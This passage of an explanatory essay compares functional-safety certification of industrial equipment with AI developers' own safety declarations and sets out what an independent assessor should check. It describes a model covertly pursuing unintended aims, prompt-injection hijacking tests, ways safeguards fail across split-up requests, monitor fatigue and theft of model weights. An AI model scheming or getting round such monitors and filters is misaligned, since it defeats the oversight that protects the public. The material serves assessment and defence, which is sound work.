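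A second comparison supports this. A reliability handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, quoted in the trade magazine Control Global, found that vendors' rates for dangerous undetected failures are often a tenth of those in general handbooks, or lower. It also estimates that random hardware failures make up only 30% to 50% of the dangerous undetected failures of sensors and valves. A prediction that covered only random failures would therefore be two to three times too low, even if it predicted those failures perfectly. If a vendor's rate is a tenth of a general handbook's, a factor of three to five remains unexplained.

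Differences between plants may explain part of the remainder. The same valve fails more often on a site that maintains it badly, and the failure rate in a maker's catalogue can hardly account for that. Exida therefore adjusts its predictions with a Site Safety Index, which grades a plant's maintenance and safety culture from 0 to 4 (best). Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, tested the adjusted predictions against plant records. They chose three valve models, each with records from a single site: a soft-seat relief valve at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, a hard-seat relief valve at an unnamed American company, and a gate valve on a North Sea platform. They split the Savannah River records into two groups because they believed the site's safety culture had changed over the 15 years.

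The rates below are in failures per billion hours, with a 70% confidence interval around each field estimate:

| Valve (site index) | Valves | Failures | Million hours | Field estimate | 70% interval | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-seat relief (1) | 131 | 1 | 3.7 | 268 | 183–905 | 226 |
| Soft-seat relief (2) | 140 | 0 | 5.5 | 99 | 29–343 | 87 |
| Hard-seat relief (2) | 8 | 1 | 1.4 | 705 | 115–2,378 | 661 |
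| Gate (3) | 60 | 0 | 1.1 | 523 | 155–1,850 | 554 |

(Two of the printed bounds don't match the paper's own formula, which gives about 480 for the lower hard-seat bound and 1,805 for the upper gate-valve bound. The predictions fall inside either way.)

All four predictions lie within their intervals and close to the estimates, and Bukowski and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support the method. That conclusion seems too strong for a study with only two failures. For groups with no failures, the researchers followed a convention of dividing 0.55 by the operating hours. If they had observed the gate valves for half as long, also without a failure, the estimate would have doubled. The intervals are also so wide that a gate-valve prediction of 185, a third of the actual prediction, would still have fallen within its interval.

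The comparison also combines all failures, including safe ones and, where relevant, external leaks, so it does not separately test the dangerous undetected failures that a SIL calculation depends on. Moving one step on the site index changed the prediction for the same soft-seat valve from 87 to 226, so a buyer who misjudges the quality of the plant's own maintenance will get the wrong rate even if the method is correct. One of the three researchers, Goble, works for Exida, which sells both the prediction software and certification.

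Much more data went into calibrating the method itself: over 150 billion unit operating hours of field experience, according to *Getting Realistic Failure Rates for SIS Verification*. That is a good reason to prefer the method to an untested database, but data used to tune a method can't also test it independently. *Product Failure Rates Vs Site-Specific Failure Rates*, a conference paper on the same technique, acknowledges that predictions and site estimates sometimes differ considerably.

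A plant can avoid much of this dispute by starting from field data. SINTEF's *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment* quotes one operator that uses the institute's field-based figures as its recommended source for SIL calculations. Those figures are industry averages, so they don't show whether one maker's valve is better or worse than the rest.

The 61508 Association says that engineers can predict equipment failure rates only to within a factor of ten, and that giving them to two or three decimal places is misleading. If so, a prediction alone is hardly enough to tell one SIL from the next, because each SIL band spans a factor of ten.

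### Diagnostics that nobody can test

A maker can lower the declared rate of dangerous undetected failures without making the device any less likely to fail, by claiming that its self-diagnosis catches more failures. Suppose a device has 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If its self-diagnosis catches 90% of them, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour remain undetected, which is the rate in the first section's example, and with a yearly test the function reaches SIL 2. If it actually catches 50%, the undetected rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and PFDavg rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻², which is SIL 1.

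In the manuals that Summers reviewed, claims above 90% were very common for programmable field devices. IEC 61511 requires the owner to test safety equipment periodically by a written procedure, and Summers argues that these tests must cover the diagnostics. Most of the manuals gave no procedure for testing the diagnostics, and many of the diagnostics could not be tested as the standard requires. The owner then relies on the claimed figure for as long as the device is in service. Summers does not name the products or say how many manuals she read, so her review shows a pattern but not how common it is.

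Her most precise case concerns the safe failure fraction, the ratio that limits how simple the hardware may be. The maker of a globe valve reported about 8.2 safe and dangerous failures combined per thousand valve-years, plus about 9.4 "no effect" failures, after which the valve still did its job. Without the no-effect failures, the safe failure fraction was 59.2%, just under the 60% that a single type A device needs for SIL 2. The analysts counted them as safe, which raised the fraction to 80.9%, although the rate of dangerous undetected failures was about 3.4 per thousand valve-years in both calculations. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has since excluded no-effect failures from the ratio.

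Summers also objects to giving a device credit for detected failures when it only raises an alarm. On paper, such a device looks nearly as good as one that shuts the plant down, but it relies on an operator to notice the alarm and protect the process by hand. Many shutdown functions exist because no operator could react in time.

### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508 offers makers another route, based on a device's operating history. The device must have a clearly limited function, and the maker must show through analysis, testing and documented experience with that specific configuration that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough. The 61508 Association says the route is meant for people with close access to the devices in service. It knows of both accredited and unaccredited certificates that rely on this route, and advises buyers to challenge the maker and the certifier about them.

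Goble gives an example of how thin such evidence can be. He asked one maker how it had certified its own product, and learned that its staff had asked a few dozen customers whether the product was working well. One customer, who had designed safety systems for over thirty years, thought it would be fine to use, and the maker accepted that as sufficient.

A customer whose shutdown valve seized last winter may honestly report that it works well if nobody has tested or needed it since. This is a bigger problem than the number of customers. To learn anything from them, the maker needed to ask how often they tested the product, what they found, and how many hours it had run.

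Makers rarely have good answers to those questions. A plant that scraps a broken transmitter sends nothing back to the factory, and Exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data* rejects makers' records of returned products as a source of absolute failure rates. For its own calibration, Exida sent engineers to a Dow chemical site in the Netherlands several times to check how the staff recorded failures and how many devices they had. According to slides from the automation company Emerson, if a plant began recording failures some years after installation, operating hours count only from the first record. For example, a valve installed 15 years ago may have only two years of usable history.

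### The wrong conditions of use

A declared level can also be correct for the operating conditions the manufacturer assumed but wrong for the buyer's. The engineer in Process Engineering was working on the design of an oil terminal, and one of the contractors wanted to use a "SIL 2 certified" controller. According to its safety manual, all the reliability data assumed operation for 16 hours a day, five days a week, which is 4,160 hours a year, whereas an oil terminal runs continuously, or 8,760 hours a year.

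Multiplying by 2.1 may not account for the whole difference, because a controller that stops every night may also run its start-up checks every morning, while at the terminal it might run for months between restarts. The engineer concluded that he had no usable data for the product. Senior managers angrily told him that the product had a SIL 2 certificate and that he should stop obstructing its use.

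In his second case, a British plant had bought a packaged unit with certificates for its transmitters and controller, but nobody had supplied the reliability of the complete safety function or said how often to test it. When a certified SIL 2 transmitter failed, the instrument engineer replaced it with a different maker's certified SIL 2 transmitter from the stores. A safety inspector later asked the engineer how he had adjusted the test interval, and the question baffled him.

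If a plant's new transmitter had three times the dangerous undetected failure rate of its old one, the plant would have to test it three times as often to keep the same average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). Both transmitters could still be within the SIL 2 band.

### Failed audits and wrong equations

Goble's post contains two more cases, both about the assessment itself. In one, a manufacturer's product failed an audit by Exida, and three months later the manufacturer self-certified it. Goble treats this as disregard for safety, but he does not say why the product failed or what changed afterwards. Three months might be enough to fix a gap in the documents, though hardly a flawed development process. In any case, a buyer who saw only the new certificate would have had no way to learn of the failed audit.

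In the other case, the certifier was accredited. It certified a mechanical device based on cycle testing, in which a machine operates the device repeatedly until a part wears out. That suits equipment that moves all day, but not a shutdown valve, which stands still and can fail because it corrodes or its parts bond together. The certifier also used invalid equations, and its dangerous failure rates were 100 times too low. In the first section's example, an error of that size left a supposed SIL 2 function failing on about one demand in five.

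So accreditation had not caught a basic error, and Goble suspects that some accreditation auditors are "not so tough". A general audit of competence and procedures can easily miss such an error, because finding it requires someone who knows how valves fail in service to read the calculation. This is also a reason to ask for the report even when the certificate is accredited.

Goble names none of the companies, and outsiders cannot check his accounts. He admits he is biased. Exida sells certification, so it competes with the other certifier and loses business whenever a maker certifies its own product.

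### The case for uncertified products

Makers who certify themselves can reasonably argue that nobody knows the design better than they do, a point Goble says he often hears. The 61508 Association partly agrees, because the engineer who assembles a safety system typically doesn't know in detail how a component works inside and has to rely on the maker for its failure data. But the maker has no direct knowledge of the plant. Knowing the design also makes the maker the best source of evidence, but under clause 8, someone who did not do the work must make the judgement. A self-declaration backed by such an independent assessment answers the objection, but the maker that telephoned a few dozen customers had no such assessment to show.

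The Association goes further, holding that certification is "neither sufficient nor necessary" to demonstrate that a product is adequately free of systematic faults. It points out that every certificate depends on something uncertified. When a certifier accepts a failure rate prediction for a complex device, the rates come from a database of standard resistors, chips and springs, which nobody expects to be certified. An engineer can apply the same principles to build a safety device from ordinary parts, and the Association thinks this can be easier and safer than buying a certified one.

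The NRC refers to nuclear industry studies which indicate that certified devices rarely fail on demand and are relatively free of design flaws. A buyer cannot tell from this how much the certificate contributed, because makers who seek certification may be more careful to begin with. Goble's remark that he has yet to see a valid self-certification has a similar weakness, since a maker with a sound self-declaration has little reason to show it to a certifier.

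Whichever document a product comes with, the Association expects the product's owner to record how it performs in service and to correct the original estimate if it was too optimistic. Many plants cannot do this. Emerson notes that process companies have widely adopted IEC 61511 but that their collection of failure data is still immature.

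## What AI developers declare about their own models

Developers of the largest AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify the safeguards required at each one. They test new models against these thresholds and report the results in a system card. In functional safety, these results would count as self-declarations, and the company has usually defined the thresholds as well.

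### Three frameworks and who decides

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its framework completely in February 2026 as version 3.0 and had amended it four times by July. The version of 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds. One concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, another concerns automated research, and two concern chemical and biological weapons:

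- CB-1 covers a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon with the potential for catastrophe.
- CB-2 covers a model that can replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could then do without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit.

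Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the controls required at each "AI Safety Level" (ASL). Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. It still uses the name ASL-3 for a set of existing safeguards, including classifiers (automatic filters that detect and block dangerous requests), access controls and protection against theft of the model.

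Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. At CB-2, the recommendation probably means security at the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, using capability tests, behavioural tests and evidence about the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The report needs approval from both only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must get an outside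 review if the Trust requests one, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses two levels. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open unprecedented ones. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

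Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment, which ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April and adds "tracked capability levels" in some fields. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before a model is widely released. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the new levels but criticises the governance section as thin, because it leaves much to internal judgement and provides little accountability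 to anyone outside the company.

All three companies therefore make the decision themselves, and all three can change the rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that twelve developers had provisions for updating their policies, but only eight had set conditions for halting their development plans.

### Two declarations of September 2026

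Anthropic declared in September that its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, has CB-1 capabilities but does not reach CB-2. In the same month, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Each declaration combines several claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Treated as CB-1; does not reach CB-2 | Meets the Critical cyber threshold |
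| Safeguards | ASL-3 protections, plus limits on biology research that could also serve weapons work | Stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring |
| Residual risk | Risk from unintended behaviour is "low" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Compliance with own policy | Safeguards match the declared capability | Safeguards are sufficient for release under the framework |

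The CB-1 claim is weaker than it sounds. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help a beginner build a weapon, and it treats Opus 5.5 the same way. It does not report finding that Opus 5.5 can provide such help. For one of the earlier models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic conceded that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

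The CB-2 claim is a finding based on tests. Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's tests, and experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found the same weaknesses. It struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot replace a scarce expert.

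These weaknesses do not all count equally. CB-2 is about a well-funded team with recent PhDs, who would catch some of the errors that other users missed and could read the papers behind the abstracts. They would find it harder to make up for a shortage of new ideas, which are a large part of what they would hire the specialist for. So the claim depends mostly on whether the testers got the model to produce its best ideas.

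The declared level also does not fully indicate which safeguards a model has. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in the same month, as CB-1, not CB-2. But it gave Sonnet 5.5 narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5 because it estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is much less capable of developing new weapons.

In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates only one residual risk, that the model behaves in unintended ways. Anthropic had raised that rating from "very low" to "low" in August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. The summary has no rating for the weapons risk that remains after safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had called that risk "low but not negligible", without giving a figure.

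Compliance means only that Anthropic followed its policy, which had changed in May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the CB-2 threshold previously described assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The model now has to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the two wordings can give different results, because a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its leading scientist. The September declaration does not establish whether Opus 5.5 would have passed the old threshold.

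OpenAI reached its claim about Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, after running internal tests for several days and receiving expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

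OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the threshold. The model can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

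The version for the public is looser. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This roughly matches the first way, but it leaves out "all severity levels" and does not mention critical systems. An assessor would need to know which wording the tests addressed.

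A company that says its model is dangerous may seem more believable than one that says its model is safe, because a Critical rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards and restrict some uses. But the rating also signals to customers that the model is extremely capable, so it is not entirely against the company's interest. If the rating is too high, the model gets more protection than it needs.

OpenAI's declaration depends more on the claim about safeguards, and an error in that claim could mean the model is more dangerous than declared. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring among the new restrictions. OpenAI also uses monitors that read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff to risky actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that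 the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The company had to judge for itself what is sufficient, because its framework does not define the word with a probability.

Compliance is also harder to establish than the release date suggests. A Critical model needs strong safeguards during development, but a developer learns that a model is Critical only after developing it far enough to test. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, so some work on a model that may already have been Critical had taken place under weaker requirements. This may not have breached the framework, depending on whether the duty to have strong safeguards begins when the model reaches Critical capability or when the company finds out.

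### "Treated as" and "cannot rule out"

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a level without asserting that the model has reached it. Anthropic does this with CB-1, and OpenAI did it in February 2026, when it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. "Cannot rule out" means that the tests do not show that the model is below the threshold.

Precautionary claims about a model's capabilities need little checking. If Opus 5.5 turns out to be useless to a beginner with bad intentions, Anthropic has restricted some customers unnecessarily, but nobody is less safe. An assessor can therefore concentrate on whether the safeguards work. A claim that a model has not reached a threshold, as with CB-2, needs stronger evidence, because a mistake leaves a dangerous model with safeguards meant for a less dangerous one.

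Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with models that it also treated as CB-1 only as a precaution. If this continues from one model to the next, Anthropic may never make a firm measurement, which would help show how much the safeguards need to do.

### How an AI level differs from a SIL

A reader who knows SILs could easily take "Critical" for something like SIL 4. The two scales differ on almost every point:

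| | Safety integrity level | AI capability level |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | One protective function | The danger a model could pose without safeguards |
| A higher grade means | More dependable protection | A more dangerous model |
| Measure | PFDavg or PFH, with requirements on hardware and working methods | Mostly a description in words, which the developer interprets |
| Conditions of use | A defined hazard in a defined plant | Many uses, most of them unknown in advance |
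| Who writes the scale | An international standards committee | The developer |
| Revisions | Two editions since 1998, with a third due in 2027 | Four amendments to Anthropic's policy from April to July 2026 |

An AI developer's safety level most closely corresponds to an early result of the hazard analysis in IEC 61508, the estimate of how bad the harm would be if nothing intervened. The next step in IEC 61508 is to calculate how much risk reduction the protection must provide. AI developers' frameworks largely omit this step. They describe the danger and specify safeguards, but don't set a target for how often the safeguards may fail.

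No one can compare levels between companies either. High in cybersecurity and CB-1 concern different dangers, and even two companies' thresholds for the same danger would have different definitions and tests. Anthropic gives one unusually concrete figure, for automated research. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company expects a model able to replace its research staff to score about 85%. Outsiders can therefore see how far away Anthropic thinks the threshold is, but the test is private to Anthropic, which also chose the 85% itself.

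Developers also change the scales while using them. In July Anthropic clarified that the research threshold does not count as crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says the threshold should capture progress that keeps accelerating, which it admits has been hard to define. OpenAI has made larger changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again because it considered the rules outdated.

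Revising a scale is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and an outdated threshold can be worse than a changing one. A declaration must therefore identify the version of the policy as well as the version of the model. System cards also change. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's twice in late September, first to add results from updated tests of the model's behaviour and then to cover new always-on agents built on it.

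Much of the reasoning behind SILs also applies to AI models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is available only through trusted-access programmes and a security product. Both have the same dangerous capabilities, so any claim that one of them is safe has to specify its configuration, as it does for a safety controller.

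The distinction between an audit and an assessment also applies to AI developers. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. Anthropic describes the review as covering procedural compliance and "not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass it and still be wrong about CB-2. This makes the review close to a functional safety audit.

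Failure targets could carry over to the safeguards, although a measured failure rate can suggest a higher SIL than the data support. Anthropic publishes some numbers that resemble a probability of failure on demand. In one test, an automated attacker tried to hijack Fable 5.1 while it operated a computer, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which would be in the SIL 3 band. But if the attempts are treated as independent trials, the data show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band.

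It is also doubtful that the attempts were independent. The two successes came in different scenarios, so the observed rate in each was 1 in 200. A real attacker who found a weak scenario would keep using it, whereas the pressure in a vessel does not adapt to a sensor's weaknesses. For another hijacking test, Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, which is a more useful measure against a persistent attacker. For Opus 5.5 it was 1.0%. Neither test covers the filters for biological weapons, but a target for those filters could take the same form.

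### The criticism from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI developers use the vocabulary of her field without its methods. Engineers in nuclear power or aviation start with a specific system and setting, identify the hazards and derive the tolerable failure rate from the harm that society will accept. AI developers start with a model that has no fixed use, test it for selected abilities and decide for themselves what is safe enough. Khlaaf and her colleague Sarah Myers West warned in 2025 that this lets companies weaken safety requirements, especially for military uses, while still appearing to meet a safety standard.

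SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, wants developers to state how much risk is tolerable, as a probability and a severity, and then derive their capability thresholds and safeguards from those numbers. CB-1 instead depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone, with no number attached. Two developers could interpret that phrase very differently, and neither could use it to calculate how well a filter has to work.

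*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 revision, says the proposed safeguards against misuse seem sensible, but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also criticises the High threshold for cybersecurity for requiring a model to automate the work, since a model might give human attackers an enormous advantage well before it could do that.

Anthropic responds to this kind of criticism in its policy. The first version, in 2023, included numbers, such as a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger point. Anthropic dropped them in 2024 because methods became outdated quickly and the science of testing could not support a precise buffer. It also found that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. Anthropic does not claim that its present approach is ideal. It admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment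 may differ greatly from another's, and says that third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

The reply is persuasive for capabilities. Nobody has a failure history for new biological weapons made with AI, so a probability of catastrophe to three decimal places would be invented. The reply is much less persuasive for safeguards such as filters and monitors. These act on demand, and a developer can test them thousands of times and decide in advance how many failures it will tolerate. A developer without such targets has chosen not to set them, though safeguards would need regular retesting against any target as attackers learn.

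### What functional-safety standards do with AI

Standards bodies have instead asked when a machine's protection system may depend on AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions the subject. A table of software techniques in Part 3 lists using artificial intelligence to correct faults as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. Machine learning also fit poorly with the rest of the standard, under which engineers are expected to trace each requirement to code that a person can review.

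ISO and the IEC returned to the question in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It offers guidance and contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

| Class | Can existing functional-safety standards cover it? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes |
| II | Not fully, but additional methods can show that it has the necessary properties |
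| III | No, and no adequate set of additional methods is known |

It also distinguishes between the ways a system can use AI. A neural network that decides when to stop a robot needs much more scrutiny than one that only helps engineers write the software, and one that cannot affect the safety function needs the least. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this guidance into requirements and to provide further guidance and worked examples. The third edition of IEC 61508 will also address AI.

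None of these documents grades what a general-purpose model could help a criminal do, so none can confirm a CB-2 or Critical declaration. They are more relevant to the safeguards. The filter in front of Opus 5.5 resembles a safety function in that it reads a request, classifies it as dangerous or not, and blocks the answer if it is. But the filter is a trained model, and no reviewer can check its learned parameters line by line as they would the program in a pressure vessel's logic unit. It would be unlikely to qualify for class I, and to place it in class II, a developer would have to show by other means that it keeps working when people try to get round it.

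## What an independent assessment of an AI safety claim should verify

Much of the evidence behind a safety declaration such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 exists only inside the company. Under Clause 8 of IEC 61508, an assessor would have access to all of it, but outside assessors of AI models have usually had access to far less.

### Safety cases

Before testing anything, an assessor has to know how the developer gets from its evidence to its conclusion. Many safety-critical industries set out this reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, gives the established definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Engineers start the safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system.

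The developer starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. Reviewers can then look for "defeaters", reasons a particular step may not hold, instead of arguing whether the whole system seems safe.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering the danger that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that such a model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and skill at covert action equal to that of the best humans. Its tests indicated that Gemini did not have both, so the company concluded that Gemini could not cause severe harm in this way.

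Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this safety case from outside Google DeepMind in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with the company. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or written it only as research. They held it to the standard for a release decision, which is harsh on a research paper but is the standard a self-declaration has to meet.

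### Levels of access

Most outside testers get black-box access, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued against relying on this alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the system itself and not just about the company's description of it. The two positions are compatible because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

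Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the possibilities into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Answers and written reasoning; versions without refusal training; filters on or off | Further training on the tester's own data; probabilities behind each word; filter responses | Full view of the model's internal workings; direct access to the filters |
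| Information | System prompt, list of safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, settings for tools | Make-up of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes that period as appropriate for most such tests. Testers often get less. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think that in one to three weeks testers can often find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

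Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within developers' reach today. AL3 is more speculative. White-box methods have worked well on models whose weights anyone can download, but in January 2026 the group knew of no outside tester who had tried them on a closed commercial model.

### The hazard and the threshold

A capability threshold is useful only if a model below it cannot cause the harm in question, so the assessor has to begin by checking the developer's analysis of how that harm could happen. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out the possible routes to harm themselves before reading the developer's version, so that they do not repeat its omissions. The assessor needs access to the hazard analysis and a chance to question the people who wrote it, because testing the model does not help with this check. Developers keep the analysis partly secret because it could guide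 an attacker.

Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether the claim covered Gemini alone or Gemini with tools and memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

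The reasoning had a more serious gap. Google DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

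Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's was well above it, and neither required anyone to hide anything. A model with access to a similar update system might also be able to cause such a loss without stealth. In that case, a perfectly run stealth test would correctly measure the model's stealth but not whether it could cause the loss. Similarly, the valve in the earlier example opened within the specified time, but too late to save the vessel.

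An assessor should also check which wording of the threshold the testers used, since a company may have more than one, as OpenAI does for its Critical level.

### What the model can do

Developers want to know the most a model can do, but a test shows only what the testers got it to do. Researchers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a task it could have done, so testers need a version without that training and with the filters off. Better tools, more attempts or further training on relevant examples can also raise the score. Charnock and colleagues expect such further training to give a more reliable upper limit on ability than questions alone.

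The assessor has to look at how hard the testers tried to get a high score from the model. A useful sign is whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If it rose from 10% to 25% with better tools and to 40% with twice the time, the final 40% reflects the testers' budget more than the model's limit.

Rerunning some of the developer's tests can confirm the reported scores, but it can't show whether those scores support the developer's safety claim. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous ability in actual use. A model may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

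To weigh such evidence, the reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They chose not to estimate these likelihoods numerically, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did the exercise found it made them think harder about the evidence, but its output was not directly useful.

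### The safeguards

An assessor needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards and how much of that the safeguards stop. A developer may publish only the results it got with the safeguards on, which can make the model look much safer than it would be if someone bypassed them.

An assessor who tests only the public product can see that a request was refused, but not which safeguard caused the refusal or how close the request came to getting through. To find out, the assessor needs the filter's score for each request and the ability to switch off parts of the system. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes in Britain and the United States this kind of access, including several versions of their filters, details of the design and a list of known weaknesses.

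Safeguards that pass individual tests can still fail when combined. A model might refuse to plan an attack in one conversation but help with every step of it across ten, none of which the filter flags. Or it might refuse a request in a chat window but comply when an automated program calls it hundreds of times. So the assessor has to test the complete product in the configuration customers get.

Some safeguards rely on staff to monitor a model, but they may trust it too much, stop noticing alerts that go off constantly, or face more output than they can read. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying what it consisted of. An assessor could test human monitoring by, for example, planting known violations among ordinary activity and counting how many the monitors catch.

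### Model weights and internal use

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters, however well those filters did in tests. The assessor has to find out where the copies are, who can reach them, and whether anyone would notice a large transfer. A developer might protect its public interface very well but keep a copy of the same model on a poorly guarded research system. These checks require security documents, interviews and permission to attempt a break-in.

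Security firms already do much of this work for banks and cloud providers, using established methods. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, but it does not show that the model weights would be safe from a well-funded government.

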